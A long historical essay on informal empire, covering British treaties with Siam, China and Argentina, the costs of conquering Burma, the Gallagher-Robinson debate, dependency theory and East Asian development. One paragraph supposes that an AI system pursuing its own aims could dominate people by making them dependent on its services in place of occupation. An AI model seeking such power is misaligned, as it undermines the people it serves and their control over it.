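# Informal empire: dominance through trade, finance and dependence

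## What informal empire means and which costs it is meant to avoid

Informal empire is effective control of important policies in a country that remains legally independent. The controlling power works through trade, loans, currency, companies and friendly governments. Historians apply the term mostly to Britain in the nineteenth century, especially in China and Latin America, though some also apply it to the United States, to France in its former African colonies and to the Soviet Union in eastern Europe. Formal empire, by contrast, is rule over a territory whose sovereignty the ruling power has taken.

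Burma and Siam, neighbouring kingdoms in mainland South-East Asia, show the difference. British forces invaded Upper Burma in 1885, removed its king and made the country part of British India. Siam, now Thailand, kept its king and its independence. But under the Bowring Treaty, which the British envoy John Bowring negotiated in Bangkok in 1855, Siam could charge British merchants an import duty of only three per cent, and opium and bullion came in free. A British consul, applying British law, judged any case in which the defendant was a British subject. The three per cent limit lasted until 1926. Vikrom Koompirochana, who traced Siam's effort to renegotiate, counts 82 years from the treaty to the end of the last British legal privileges.

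### Control and influence

The political scientist Michael Doyle holds that an empire exists wherever one society effectively controls another, with or without formal rule. Annexation is therefore only one way of getting an empire. The definition has to separate control from influence, because otherwise every trade between unequal countries would count as empire. A large buyer influences what its suppliers grow, and a nervous lender influences a borrower's budget. Such influence shifts the weaker party's choices somewhat, whereas control makes it repeatedly do what it would otherwise refuse.

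Barton and Bennett (2010), in *Forestry as Foreign Policy*, a study of Britain's hold on the teak forests of northern Siam, set three requirements for informal empire. Historians have to show that one nation's government or elite exercised legal power inside the other country, dominated its economy in practice, and strongly influenced policies there that were critical to the stronger country's interests. Siam under the Bowring Treaty easily meets the legal requirement. A country would fail it if foreign bankers wrote its budget but its own courts tried foreigners like anyone else. Doyle's definition covers that country too, so it seems better for cases of control through debt or currency. Under it, consular courts are evidence of control, not a condition of it. Doyle is stricter on policy, though, because he requires control, and strong influence can fall short of that.

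Dean (1976), in *British Informal Empire*, an examination of China, required that the weaker government bend to its own disadvantage and that at least some of the stronger country's subjects profit. China often did bend to British pressure, as when its new foreign office exempted foreign goods from an inland war tax and opened the coastal trade to British ships, which the treaties had not required. A treaty also fixed the duties collected by the largely British-led customs service, so China could not raise them to protect its own industries. Dean nonetheless thought the claims for informal empire extravagant, and pointed to scholars who had found the China trade small and not very profitable. He saw no great practical difference between an unprofitable informal empire and one that never existed. The difference does matter when assessing what control costs, because a power can get its way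 and still lose money.

Attard (2022), in *Informal Empire*, found that the idea of informal empire was in circulation long before historians settled on a name for it. In 1870 Herman Merivale, the senior official at the India Office in London, described Britain's position between India and Japan as "almost an empire, in all but in name". Historians of the 1930s used "informal empire" for a purely economic sphere. John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson, whose 1953 article made the term famous, tied it to political power, and historians have disagreed ever since about how broadly to define "empire".

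### Why conquest was expensive

A power that governs through trade hopes to avoid what Dean lists as the burdens of colonial government: administration, military security and public works. Upper Burma shows how heavy the military burden could be. In *The Pacification of Burma*, Sir Charles Crosthwaite (1912) recalled that invasion and annexation took hardly a month, but pacification took four years, during most of which he ran the civil administration. The government gave Parliament the following figures in February 1887, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

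| | Conquest, to the end of 1885 | Imposing order, to the end of 1886 |
|---|---|---|
| Men engaged | 9,546 | 31,571 |
| Killed in action or died of wounds | 10 | 131 |
| Died of disease | 78 | 967 |
| Cost in rupees | 2 million | 12.15 million |

Holding the country for a year thus cost six times as much as taking it, and killed twelve times as many of the occupying force. The minister could give no figure for the Burmese villagers who died. The expense did not fall quickly. A year later, Hansard recorded extra army charges of 11.6 million rupees for 1886–87 and an estimated 13.5 million for 1887–88. It also recorded a peak of 27,859 troops in February 1887. In 1890 there were still 11,000, according to Hansard's *Number of Troops in Burma*. By the minister's ratio, that was about one soldier for every 450 inhabitants, not counting the police.

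Distance adds to such costs. The force a power can apply declines as distance from its home base grows, an effect the economist Kenneth Boulding named the loss-of-strength gradient in 1962. Anderton and Carter (2012), in *Geography and Technology of Conflict*, note that Boulding adapted the model from the economics of spatial competition, which studies how sellers in different places divide a market. Demarest, Welch and Bartles (2016), in *Risk Distance*, set out the simplest version. Two countries sit at either end of a line, and each is strongest at home and loses strength steadily as it moves towards the other. The two are equally strong at some point between them, however unequal their total strength.

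With straight-line losses the point is easy to find. Let A have strength *a* at home and B strength *b*, let *d* be the distance between them, and let each lose *c* for every kilometre travelled. At *x* kilometres from A, the two are equal when

*a* − *cx* = *b* − *c*(*d* − *x*), which gives *x* = *d*/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2*c*.

As an invented example, suppose that A has 120 units of strength and B has 60, that they are 1,000 kilometres apart, and that each loses 0.1 units per kilometre from home. Their strength is equal 800 kilometres from A. At B's capital, A can bring only 20 units against 60, although it is twice as strong overall. To prevail there, it needs either more than 160 units at home or depots and bases along the way. If these halve its losses, A arrives with 70 units, more than B's 60. Boulding reasoned similarly when he suggested that the United States would gain more from stationing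 forces in Europe than from enlarging its total arsenal. But the garrison at a forward base has to be fed. Demarest and colleagues repeat an office estimate, which they admit they cannot document, that an American soldier's lunch in Arghandab, in southern Afghanistan, cost about $130. They guessed that a Taliban fighter's lunch might have cost $10.

Boulding also thought that cheaper transport and long-range missiles had made the gradient matter less. But distance was only part of the cost of empire. Upper Burma bordered territory that Britain already held, and three-quarters of the troops there at the peak were Indian. Armed resistance and disease accounted for more of the cost there than transport did, and faster steamships would not have stopped villagers from fighting the new government.

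*A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (2026) models the rise and decline of territorial empires with a single growth curve, in which military commitments and administration slow growth. The Dutch and Danish empires do not meet the model's assumptions because they grew mainly through decentralised commercial networks. This is at most a hint that trading empires had different costs, since the model assumes that these burdens slow growth and does not measure what either kind of empire spent.

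### Annexation and a treaty compared

The case for informal empire rests on arithmetic. The figures below are hypothetical and in arbitrary units per year.

| | Annexation | Trade treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from trade | 4 | 4 |
| Taxes collected | 6 | 0 |
| Garrison | −7 | 0 |
| Administration, or a consul and court | −3 | −0.5 |
| Public works | −2 | 0 |
| Share of a naval squadron | 0 | −1.5 |
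| Net | −2 | +2 |

If annexation brings in 10 units and costs 12, a power does better to sign a treaty that brings in only 4 but costs 2, because it gains 2 units instead of losing 2.

Different figures can erase the treaty's advantage. If the garrison's cost falls from 7 units to 3, roughly the proportion by which troop numbers in Upper Burma fell between 1887 and 1890, annexation also nets 2, leaving aside the original cost of conquest. Annexation may therefore do as well as the treaty if the ruling power can wait for the garrison to shrink. The treaty stays cheap only while the weaker country keeps to it, and one punitive expedition costing 20 units every ten years would wipe out the whole gain. The result also depends on the naval squadron, because a power that keeps a fleet for other reasons can threaten a distant port for very little, while a power without one has to build it first.

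China fits this calculation fairly well. Britain fought two wars there, in 1839–42 and 1858–60, which Dean calls minor engagements by the standard of total British military power, and afterwards won one concession after another without fighting. But it could not get everything this way. When British merchants asked in 1862 for Shanghai to become a free port, the Foreign Office refused because diplomats judged that the pressure needed to make China agree would do British trade more harm than good. A treaty power also has to share the advantages it wins. Within a year and a half of Bowring's visit, the United States and France had treaties with Siam on much the same terms, though neither had paid for the British fleet.

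### Three questions for any claimed case

Anyone who claims to have found an informal empire owes an answer to three questions:

1. What did the weaker party do that it would otherwise have refused?
2. What did this cost the stronger party?
3. What force stood behind it?

The first question is the hardest to answer because nobody can observe what a government would have done if left alone. The best indirect evidence is that the government had earlier refused the same demand or later tried to escape it.

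In 1850 Siamese officials turned down a British request for lower duties and consular courts, but in 1855 they granted both by treaty. Part of the change was probably a free choice, because Mongkut, who had become king in between, was well disposed towards Westerners. Siam's foreign trade also grew under the treaty. Later events are stronger evidence that Siam was not free to leave the arrangement, since governments seldom give up territory to end one they could simply drop. In 1909 Siam ceded four Malay states to Britain in the same treaty that ended most British consular jurisdiction, and it needed another treaty, in 1925, to regain control of its tariff.

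Britain's costs were small and consisted of a few diplomatic missions, a consulate and a court. It got the treaty without firing a shot, but it had considered sending warships after the refusal of 1850, and it had defeated China in the first of their two wars only thirteen years earlier. On this evidence, Britain controlled Siam's import duty and its jurisdiction over British subjects, but not its government as a whole.

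A treaty that keeps tariffs low is one of several instruments of informal empire. A large economy can make access to its market depend on whether a partner complies. Creditors can make new loans depend on how a government taxes and spends, or take over its customs revenue when it defaults. A state that issues the currency in which others save and trade can cut them off from payments. A foreign company that owns a country's railways, mines or plantations can press the government for favourable laws and tax terms. An outside power can rule through a client regime, a nominally independent government that depends on that power to stay in office. Whoever controls a chokepoint, a point in a network that others must pass through, can threaten to close it.

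The same question now arises about artificial intelligence. An AI system pursuing its own aims, or a company that owned a very capable one, would have few soldiers and no colonial administrators. A state with a lead in AI might have both but prefer not to use them. For any of these, making other people dependent on its services would be the obvious substitute for occupation, provided that informal empire was as cheap as it looked. It may have looked cheap only because the navy supporting it had already been paid for.

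## The view that trade and loans did the work of conquest for Britain, and its critics

Most modern argument about informal empire starts from *The Imperialism of Free Trade*, an article by the Cambridge historians Gallagher and Robinson (1953). It attacked an account of the British Empire shared by the empire's admirers and enemies. In that account, British governments in the middle of the nineteenth century believed in free trade and had little interest in colonies, but after about 1880 they lost faith in free trade and seized whatever land they could. Historians had reached this view by looking only at the territory Britain formally ruled, which Gallagher and Robinson compared to judging an iceberg by the part above the water.

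Britain took New Zealand, the Gold Coast, Natal, Punjab, Sind and Hong Kong between 1841 and 1851, which fits poorly with the view that ministers at the time did not care for colonies. Meanwhile, most British money, goods and emigrants went to places outside the Empire.

| | Total | Share going to the formal empire |
|---|---|---|
| Credit built up abroad, 1815–1880 | £1,187 million | No more than one-sixth |
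| Investment abroad by 1913 | £3,975 million | Something less than half |
| Emigrants, 1812–1914 | Over 20 million | A little over 30 per cent |
| British exports, in any year of the century | – | Never much more than one-third |

Gallagher and Robinson argued that British industry needed food, raw materials and customers, and so drew one region after another into trade with Britain. In their account, the government used its power only where local politics obstructed that trade or endangered its routes, and the local state was too weak to resist. It might then send warships or press for a treaty. Once the country had a government that kept order, admitted British goods and paid its debts, Britain had less reason to interfere and did so less often. Britain annexed territory as a last resort, when informal means had failed to secure its interests. They summed up the policy as "trade with informal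 control if possible; trade with rule when necessary".

Britain gained its trading advantage in Brazil by treaty. The British navy carried the Portuguese royal family there after Portugal's breach with Napoleon, and in 1810 the British envoy extracted a treaty from them that set lower duties on British goods than on Portugal's own. In southern Africa, Britain let the Boer republics govern themselves between 1852 and 1877 but kept them away from the coast, so they depended on British ports. In tropical Africa, ministers first tried spheres of influence and chartered companies. They turned to annexation because rival powers were moving in and because they found few large African states to work through. In Egypt, the troops Britain sent in 1882 to restore a friendly government ended up staying.

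At least £989 million of the credit built up by 1880 lay outside the formal empire, but this does not show that Britain controlled the borrowers. *Widening The Gap*, by the historian John Darwin, cites estimates that Europe was the main destination for British investment in 1865 and North America in the mid-1870s. Britain controlled neither France nor the United States. Gallagher and Robinson themselves record that American manufacturers won tariffs against British goods, over the objections of regions that depended on trade with Britain. The table measures how far British business spread, and control has to be shown separately for each country.

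Their formula is also hard to prove wrong, because it treats every annexation as a failure of informal means and every decision not to annex as their success. Testing it would require a region that was valuable, obstructive and weak but that Britain left alone, or one that it invaded for none of these reasons. Darwin describes some cases that are awkward for the formula. In South Africa, Britain twice advanced its frontier and twice pulled it back between 1842 and 1881. On the Gold Coast, it went from talk of leaving to a punitive war in under ten years. He attributes these reversals to party politics, money troubles and the confusion of frontier warfare, and adds that missionaries and settlers had their own uses for British power. In other work, which Attard describes, Darwin concluded that informal empire was the most influence Victorian governments could get in such regions, not the most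 they wanted. If those governments lacked the means to conquer a country, they saved nothing by not conquering it.

### Local partners and London lenders

Gallagher and Robinson used local politics to explain why an independent government would go on cooperating with Britain. They argued that once a country depended on foreign trade, the people who had grown rich from that trade worked to preserve the conditions it required, so Britain did not have to.

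Robinson built this into a general theory in a 1972 essay. *El teórico, el artista y las flores de papel* (Besseghini 2025) recounts that Robinson thought older theories dwelt too much on what Europeans wanted. European motives could not explain why Britain and its rivals left some countries alone even when they had money or strategic plans there. In his view, the outcome depended on whether powerful local groups cooperated or resisted.

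Historians use the term "collaborating elites" for powerful local people who gain from serving the outside power's interests. Robinson did not think of them as puppets, because they used foreign money and backing for their own purposes. The settlers of Australia and the landowners of Argentina already wanted exports and railways, and Robinson called the white colonist "the ideal, prefabricated collaborator". While such people hold office, they do much of the work of a colonial administration at their own expense. If they lose office, the outside power must either give up its position or pay for an intervention. Collaborators are hard to tell apart from other people in business, because a landowner might ship beef to London for profit whether or not an informal empire existed.

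Peter Cain and Anthony Hopkins, in a 1993 history of British imperialism, traced British power less to the factories of the north than to the City of London, the capital's financial district. They later described that power in terms borrowed from the political economist Susan Strange, which Hopkins explains in *Informal Empire in Argentina* (1994). Relational power is the ability to come out ahead in a particular bargain. Structural power is the ability to decide what choices the other side has and what rules it must bargain under. Strange named four sources of structural power: control over credit, production, security, and knowledge and beliefs.

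Hopkins thought many critics of informal empire had looked only at the bargaining over terms, and so wrongly concluded that Britain and the countries it dealt with were equals. Suppose a government wants to build a railway and can borrow the money only in London. It may bargain the interest rate down from six per cent to five, but it must still honour its old debts and treat British companies well, or nobody will lend to it at all.

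### The critics' case

The most persistent of those critics was D. C. M. Platt, who began his attack with *The Imperialism of Free Trade: Some Reservations* (1968) and continued it for almost twenty years. His central objection, in Besseghini's account, was that British diplomats followed settled rules, the most important of which was not to take sides for private interests. They would protect a British trader against discrimination or a broken treaty, but would not help him win business. If a foreign government let its currency fall, British creditors lost money, but the Foreign Office considered this lawful and saw no grounds to intervene. It dismissed several representatives who had been too generous in protecting British interests. It began to promote British firms only late in the nineteenth century, when rival governments were pushing the claims of their own, and it reserved the threat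 of force for a few strategic sectors in countries such as Persia and China.

Platt also thought the dates were wrong. Britain kept its own protective tariffs until the 1840s, so it could hardly have been running an imperialism of free trade before then, and in a 1973 article he argued that its trade with Latin America, China and the Levant was still small. The new Latin American republics were free to raise their tariffs, and did. In 1815 the British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, had even refused a Spanish offer of trading privileges. In its treaties, Britain usually sought the same access as other countries. Platt took imperialism to mean deliberate control, and he did not count an open door as control. He also reversed Robinson's theory of elites, arguing that foreign businessmen in Latin America needed local partners more than the partners needed them.

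He did accept that informal empire had existed in parts of the Levant and the Far East at the end of the century, where the other powers recognised British predominance.

Platt overstated his case on trade. Besseghini cites Manuel Llorca-Jaña, a historian of the textile trade, who found that Platt clearly played down British commerce with South America before 1850. Stanley and Barbara Stein complained that he ignored both goods passing through other countries and the silver with which Latin Americans could pay for imports. His account of the Foreign Office has held up better, though the diplomatic historian Zara Steiner saw a wide middle ground between what agents on the spot could do and what London would forbid.

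Even if Platt was right about the rules, they do not settle the matter, because Gallagher and Robinson also expected Britain to leave cooperative governments alone. A lack of intervention is consistent both with Britain having no control over a country and with its control working smoothly. The useful evidence comes from times when a government stopped cooperating.

Argentina became the main test case because British investors put so much money into a country that Britain never ruled. Harry Ferns had written of an informal empire there in 1953, but in 1960 he concluded that if imperialism meant control through political power, the verdict on Britain was "Not Guilty". Andrew Thompson (1992), in *Informal Empire?*, reached a similar verdict. According to Hopkins, Thompson applied three tests: how much indirect power Britain had, how the two countries divided the gains, and whether Argentina's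 landed elite served Britain or acted for itself.

Thompson called Britain's informal empire in Argentina "in essence a myth". He found British influence very limited before the 1870s. It grew after that, but other foreign banks competed with British ones, and American firms moved into the meat-packing industry in 1907. Both countries gained from the trade, and exporting was Argentina's most promising route to development anyway. The Argentine elite cultivated British connections because they suited its own interests.

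Hopkins conceded Thompson's case for the period before 1870. He disputed the rest mainly on the ground that Thompson's tests could not rule out British control. An imperial power pursuing its own interests may also enrich the other country, so shared gains are compatible with control. So is a self-interested elite, which Robinson had assumed in his theory. Britain's main interest in Argentina was finance, and Hopkins argued that neither French nor German lenders offered serious competition in that field before 1914. The American meat-packers may even have helped British finance, because export earnings paid the interest on British loans.

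He also showed how lopsided the relationship was. In 1913 Argentina did about 28 per cent of its foreign trade with Britain, while Britain did less than 5 per cent of its own with Argentina. By 1914 foreigners, mostly British, owned roughly half of Argentina's fixed assets other than land.

Hopkins was right that neither gains nor elites can be used to distinguish control from its absence. But he made his own case easier by defining power broadly. He thought it too narrow to define power as getting people to do what they would not otherwise do, and included helping them to do what they could not manage alone. By that definition, every bank has power over every customer whose house it finances. Much of what he describes is strong influence in the sense used here, and becomes control only if Argentina gave way on something it wanted to keep. He wrote of an "informal imperialism" that secured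 Britain's financial interests, but left open whether it amounted to an informal empire until somebody had also studied Argentina's foreign policy, defence and education.

Thompson later softened his tone. In 2008 he allowed that informal empire was "still worth debating" rather than calling it a myth, but this was not a retraction.

### How much of the quarrel is about words

Attard thinks the critics objected above all to the use of one word, "empire", for so many different relationships. Gallagher and Robinson had applied it both to action by the British state, such as the gunboats and treaty ports in China, and to the influence Britain gained where local leaders wanted its markets and capital for their own reasons. In Argentina, Attard notes, leaders welcomed British trade without any push from London. Gallagher himself eventually preferred to speak of a British "world system", and Darwin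 took up the phrase.

Whether Britain's role in Argentina counts as imperialism can depend on the definition. In a 1980 passage quoted in *Is Imperialism Good for Growth*, the historian Charles Jones took imperialism to mean colonisation, or the exploitation of a dependent territory in the service of a foreign state. By that standard he saw no British imperialism in Argentina, since neither British capitalists nor the British state had wanted it. Yet in the same article, as Hopkins points out, Jones wrote that "large sections of the Argentine economy were controlled from London". The two statements are compatible, because private owners can run a country's railways and banks without direction from a government.

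Leaving the word aside, Thompson and Hopkins both found that Britain had little control before about 1870 and that British interests grew hugely afterwards. Their factual disagreement is over whether Argentina could have borrowed elsewhere and whether its debts made it do things it would otherwise have refused.

### Argentina under pressure

Argentina stopped cooperating twice, first under General Juan Manuel de Rosas, its dictator for most of the years from 1829 to 1852. His designs on Montevideo, across the River Plate, led to the closing of the river to trade. Britain intervened several times in the 1840s to reopen it, but did not gain control of Argentina. Even Gallagher and Robinson attributed the fall of Rosas less to British action than to the pull of British trade. Darwin goes further. He grants that the navy could blockade a Latin American coast for a while, but sees little evidence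 that it could impose economic change in Argentina, Peru or Brazil.

The second time was the debt crisis of 1890. During the 1880s Argentina's exports doubled, but its foreign debt grew sevenfold while world prices for meat and wheat were falling. It had to make fixed debt payments out of export earnings that rose and fell. When the payments came into doubt, President Miguel Juárez Celman fell from power, and Barings, the London bank most involved in Argentine loans, nearly failed before the Bank of England organised a rescue.

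For a few months, each country depended on the other. Thompson argues that steps taken in Buenos Aires did as much to save Barings as the Bank of England did. He cites measures taken by the finance minister, Vicente López, and General Julio Roca's proposal to buy back the city's waterworks from a British-registered company. He also notes that creditors had to be generous if they wanted to recover their money and keep a growing market. Hopkins replies that both countries were involved, but not equally. The crisis ended in 1893 with the Romero Agreement, which let Argentina put off paying full interest for several years.

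The sale of Argentina's state railways is the best candidate for something the government did that it would otherwise have refused. It had been trying to build a nationally owned network, but to meet the terms of the settlement it had to cut spending and raise money, so it sold state railway companies to foreign buyers, most of them British. It had looked for another lender, but in 1892 it failed to find finance in the United States. This looks like control, because the government reversed its own policy under pressure from creditors it could not replace.

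The rest of the evidence is weaker. Argentina resumed full interest payments in 1897, a year early, returned to the gold standard in 1899 and then borrowed heavily again. A government desperate to escape its creditors is unlikely to have done that. Platt also thought Argentina could have regained its railways, because by 1910 its credit was strong enough for the government to borrow the money to buy the British lines, though it would most likely have borrowed that money in London.

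Unlike Siam under the Bowring Treaty, Argentina set its own tariffs. They stayed friendly to foreign business, but the government needed trade and customs revenue to fund itself and service its debts. The Radical Civic Union, which won power in 1916, had promised to end the country's reliance on exports and foreign capital but did not do so. To explain this, Thompson cites T. H. Moran, who compared Argentina with Australia and argued that no powerful group in Argentina supported protecting industry because none stood to gain from it. That suggests a domestic obstacle more than a British veto, although British trade had helped make the exporters so strong.

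On this evidence, British creditors controlled what happened to the state railways in the 1890s and strongly influenced public finance for much longer. But forcing one sale is not the same as repeatedly making a government do things it would otherwise refuse to do.

Argentina cost the British state very little after the 1840s. Private investors bore most of the losses, through delayed interest payments, and the City had to put up guarantees to save Barings. Gallagher and Robinson's argument fits this case well, because Argentina's own politicians restored the country's credit and Britain did not have to send anyone to do it.

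No military force backed the settlement. Some people in Buenos Aires feared that Britain would intervene, but Hopkins treats this as a misperception. They had good reason, though, to fear that nobody would lend to them again. No single person in London controlled that threat. Darwin points out that financial power was divided among competing firms, and he doubts whether the City "had a mind at all". Lenders acting separately could still press Argentina to pay, since each of them wanted to be paid, but it is much harder to see how they could have made it change an alliance or fight a war. The American consul in Buenos Aires, whom Hopkins quotes, thought the British were as deeply involved there as in one of their own colonies, in "everything, except politics". In Siam and China, by contrast, where it had warships within reach, Britain had gained control of tariffs and courts.

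## The view that the world economy keeps poorer countries dependent, and the countries that escaped

Argentina's creditors had no common plan in the 1890s, yet together they pushed its government into selling state railways. Dependency theorists see such uncoordinated pressure as normal for poorer countries. They argue that ordinary trade and investment keep these countries subordinate even when no government is trying to control them. In their view, markets have most of the effect that Gallagher and Robinson attributed to warships and treaties, so a dominant power could keep its position without any policy towards the countries it dominates.

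The theory developed in Latin America between the late 1940s and the 1970s. Its proponents divide the world economy into a core of rich industrial countries and a periphery of poorer countries that supply the core with raw materials and borrow from it. *Raul Prebisch and the Origins of the Doctrine of Unequal Exchange* traces much of the later theory to Raúl Prebisch, an Argentine economist who later headed the United Nations' economic commission for Latin America.

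### How trade could favour the core

Prebisch (1950), in *The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems*, disputed the standard economic view that countries such as Argentina and Brazil had little reason to build factories. On that view, manufactured goods would get cheaper as industry abroad became more productive, so farmers everywhere would share the gain when they bought them. Prebisch argued that this had not happened. Hans Singer, another economist, published a similar argument in the same month. Toye and Toye (2012), in *The Origins and Interpretation of the Prebisch-Singer Thesis*, give the usual definition of Prebisch and Singer's thesis, which is that the prices of raw materials fall relative to those of manufactures over the long run.

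Prebisch illustrated the mechanism with invented numbers. Raw-material producers and industrial producers each contribute half of a finished product, and at first each group can buy 100 units of it. Output per worker then rises from 100 to 120 in raw materials and from 100 to 160 in industry, an average of 140. Who benefits depends on what happens to wages and profits.

| | Incomes stay the same | Incomes rise 20% in raw materials and 80% in industry |
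|---|---|---|
| Price of raw materials | 83.3 | 100 |
| Price of finished goods | 71.4 | 107.1 |
| Finished goods that raw-material producers can buy | 140 | 112 |
| Finished goods that industrial producers can buy | 140 | 168 |

If incomes stay the same, prices fall in line with costs. Raw-material producers have 120 units to sell, and each buys about 1.17 finished goods (83.3 ÷ 71.4), so they can buy 140 in total. If industrial incomes rise faster than industrial output, finished goods become more expensive, and the same 120 units buy only 112. Total output is 280 in both cases, but in the second, 28 units go to the core instead of the periphery. The periphery is still better off than before, but by less than its own productivity rose.

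Prebisch attributed the faster rise of industrial incomes to booms and slumps. In a boom, the periphery does well because raw-material prices rise more sharply than industrial ones. But trade unions and competition for workers also push up wages in the core, which do not fall in the slump. Manufacturers therefore cut what they pay for raw materials, and unorganised plantation and mine workers cannot resist. Over several cycles, the periphery loses more in the slumps than it gained in the booms. Migration might have evened out wages, but rich countries protected their living standards by limiting it.

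In Prebisch's account, unions defend their wages and manufacturers their profits, but nobody wants to hold Latin America back. He did not judge the rich countries, and even allowed that one could argue they had no obligation to share the gains from their efficiency.

### From unequal trade to a world system

Prebisch still wanted more trade, because exports paid for the machinery that new industries needed. Andre Gunder Frank, a Chicago-trained economist who moved to Latin America in the early 1960s, thought the region's ties to the core were the cause of its poverty. Frank (1966), in *The Development of Underdevelopment*, criticised historians for studying the rich countries and neglecting the colonies. As Laclau summarised his view in *Feudalism and Capitalism in Latin America*, today's rich countries had once been undeveloped but never underdeveloped. Their relations with poorer countries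 had produced underdevelopment. In Frank's model, landowners and merchants drew a surplus from the countryside, provincial towns passed it to the capital, and the capital passed it abroad.

Frank's theory had testable consequences. Countries in the periphery should grow fastest when their ties to the core are weakest, and he thought Latin American industry had grown fastest during the two world wars and the Depression for this reason. The poorest regions should be those that once had the closest ties, such as the old sugar lands of north-eastern Brazil.

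Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a Brazilian sociologist and later the country's president, and Enzo Faletto, a Chilean historian, found this too mechanical. In *Dependency and Development in Latin America* (1969) they argued that outside pressures worked through local classes and alliances, so the results varied by country. Robinson made a similar point about collaborating elites a few years later. Cardoso later called what he saw in Brazil "associated-dependent development". Foreign companies, the state and local business together built real industries, but these relied on foreign technology and finance, and mostly served the minority who could afford goods such as cars.

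Something similar may be happening in Central and Eastern Europe. Bartha (2026), in *Configurations, not thresholds*, compared 34 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2000, 2010 and 2020. By 2010 all six Central and Eastern European members in the study had adopted a strategy of attracting foreign investment and technology. That strategy can become a trap, because little of the exports' value is created at home and rising wages make those exports less competitive. By 2020 only Estonia had completed the next stage, which depends more on domestic strengths. All six are far richer than the countries Frank wrote about, so this dependence has come with growth.

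The American sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein applied the argument to the whole world. In *The Modern World-System*, published from 1974, he described a single division of labour that had begun in Europe in the sixteenth century and spread across many independent states. He placed a semi-periphery between the core and the periphery, made up of countries with some features of each. In his account, countries could move up or down, but the three layers remained. The leading state could also change, as when the United States replaced Britain, but the periphery stayed dependent.

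None of this yet amounts to informal empire by the definition of control used here. A country whose coffee buys fewer tractors every year is losing out, but nobody has made it do something it would otherwise refuse. Dependence becomes control only when somebody can use it, as Albert Hirschman argued in 1945, describing how a large state could threaten to cut off a smaller one's trade. Dependency theorists add a reason why the smaller country might have so few alternatives.

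### What happened to raw-material prices

Prebisch took his evidence from British trade statistics. A quantity of raw materials that bought 100 units of manufactures in 1876–80 bought 85.8 in 1911–13 and 64.1 in 1936–38. He admitted that the index did not account for improvements in quality, and a tractor of 1938 could do far more than a steam engine of 1880. British import prices also included the cost of shipping, which fell steeply in the nineteenth century, so raw materials could get cheaper in London without the exporter receiving less. *Trends and Cycles in Real Commodity Prices* notes that earlier researchers had found a nineteenth-century boom in the periphery's terms of trade, the ratio of its export prices to its import prices.

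Later economists assembled much longer records. Harvey, Kellard and colleagues (2010), in *The Prebisch-Singer Hypothesis*, tested the relative prices of 25 commodities, using data from the seventeenth century to the twenty-first. Eleven showed a significant downward trend over all or part of the period. In later work, Harvey and colleagues found that relative commodity prices fell overall from 1650 to 2010, and that the decline mostly sped up from one period to the next.

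The fall in prices is real for many commodities, but not for all. It is also weaker evidence of exploitation than it looks. If a mine doubles its output per worker while the price of copper falls by a quarter, the miners can still earn more than before. Harvey and colleagues thought technology was a plausible cause of the decline. Prebisch needed to show that incomes in the periphery had lagged behind its productivity, but he conceded that nobody had good figures on productivity there.

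Dependence on raw materials has lasted. *The State of Commodity Dependence 2025*, a report by the United Nations trade agency UNCTAD, found that commodities made up over 60 per cent of goods exports in 95 of 143 developing economies in 2021–2023. Counting rich countries too, the number of dependent economies had fallen only from 106 to 103 in about a decade. But the list includes rich countries such as Australia, Norway, Iceland and New Zealand, so exporting raw materials does not by itself keep a country poor. Prebisch's argument can explain Australia, where miners have long had strong unions, but only if the explanation rests on how a country's society is organised rather than on what it sells.

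### How many countries became rich

If the world economy holds poorer countries back, few of them should have become rich. Only 13 of the 101 economies with middle incomes in 1960 later did so, according to a much-cited World Bank count repeated in the World Economic Forum's *Can China escape the middle income trap?* (2016). Shek, who gives the total as 15, lists five in East Asia: Hong Kong, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan.

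The World Bank's *Middle income trap hinders progress in 108 developing countries* (2024) gives a newer count that looks more encouraging, with 34 economies having moved from middle to high income since 1990 and 108 still in the middle. More than a third of the 34 had either benefited from joining the European Union or discovered oil. The older count measured incomes relative to those of other countries, but this one uses thresholds that rise only with inflation, so a country can cross the line without gaining on the United States. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2024* (2024) shows little progress by the relative measure, since the median middle-income country has never had more than a tenth of American income per head since 1970. The latest classification, in the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), moved six economies up a category, but none to high income.

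These counts do not show that anything is holding the other countries back. In *Middle-Income Traps*, Im and Rosenblatt examined how countries move between income groups and found little support for a trap specific to middle-income countries. *Converging to Convergence* documents that poorer countries as a whole have also been growing faster than rich ones since 2000. Trade deepened during those years, which is a serious problem for Frank's argument.

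But the catching up may have been fragile. Global Issues' *World Inequality Still Rising Despite Some Convergence* (2024) links part of it to high commodity prices between 2004 and 2014. A boom of that kind would fade when prices fell, much as Prebisch would have expected. The Global Development Institute, using data up to 2024, found that convergence among countries in the global South stalled after about 2015, and that the gap between countries widens when China and India are excluded.

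### How South Korea and Taiwan escaped

South Korea's income per head rose from about $1,200 in 1960 to $33,000 in 2023, according to the World Bank. Like Taiwan, it had been a Japanese colony that supplied Japan with rice. A dependency theorist could reasonably have expected both to stay in the periphery permanently.

In Taiwan and South Korea, land reform changed politics first. In 1949 Taiwan capped farm rents at 37.5 per cent of the main crop, and in 1953 it made landlords sell most of their tenanted land. South Korea limited holdings to about three hectares. After the reforms, neither country had a landed class like Argentina's, strong enough to obstruct industry.

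South Korea's government then took control of the commercial banks in 1961, which allowed it to decide who could borrow cheaply. Other governments also gave cheap loans, often to their friends. In *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), the economist Alice Amsden argued that South Korea did better because it demanded results, and companies that missed their export targets risked losing their credit. Exports were a good test because foreign customers had no reason to buy poor products to please the Korean government. Robert Wade made a related case in *Governing the Market* (1990), mainly about Taiwan, where the state relied more on public enterprises and smaller private firms.

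In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), the sociologist Peter Evans tried to explain why so few governments could do this. He argued that officials had to be independent enough to refuse favours, yet close enough to business to know what would work. South Korea's civil service, which recruited by competitive examination, came near to this. The same tools often failed elsewhere. VoxDev's *Manufacturing revolutions* cites Evans on how favour-seeking and predation undermined industrial policies in Latin America and Africa.

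Both governments also set the terms on which foreign companies could enter. South Korea preferred foreign loans and licences to foreign-owned factories, so it had few foreign companies to nationalise. According to the World Bank, Samsung, once a noodle-maker, learned to make televisions by licensing technology from Sanyo and NEC of Japan. Taiwan admitted more foreign firms but attached conditions. It made Singer, the American sewing-machine company, buy most of its parts locally, and local suppliers learned to meet Singer's standards.

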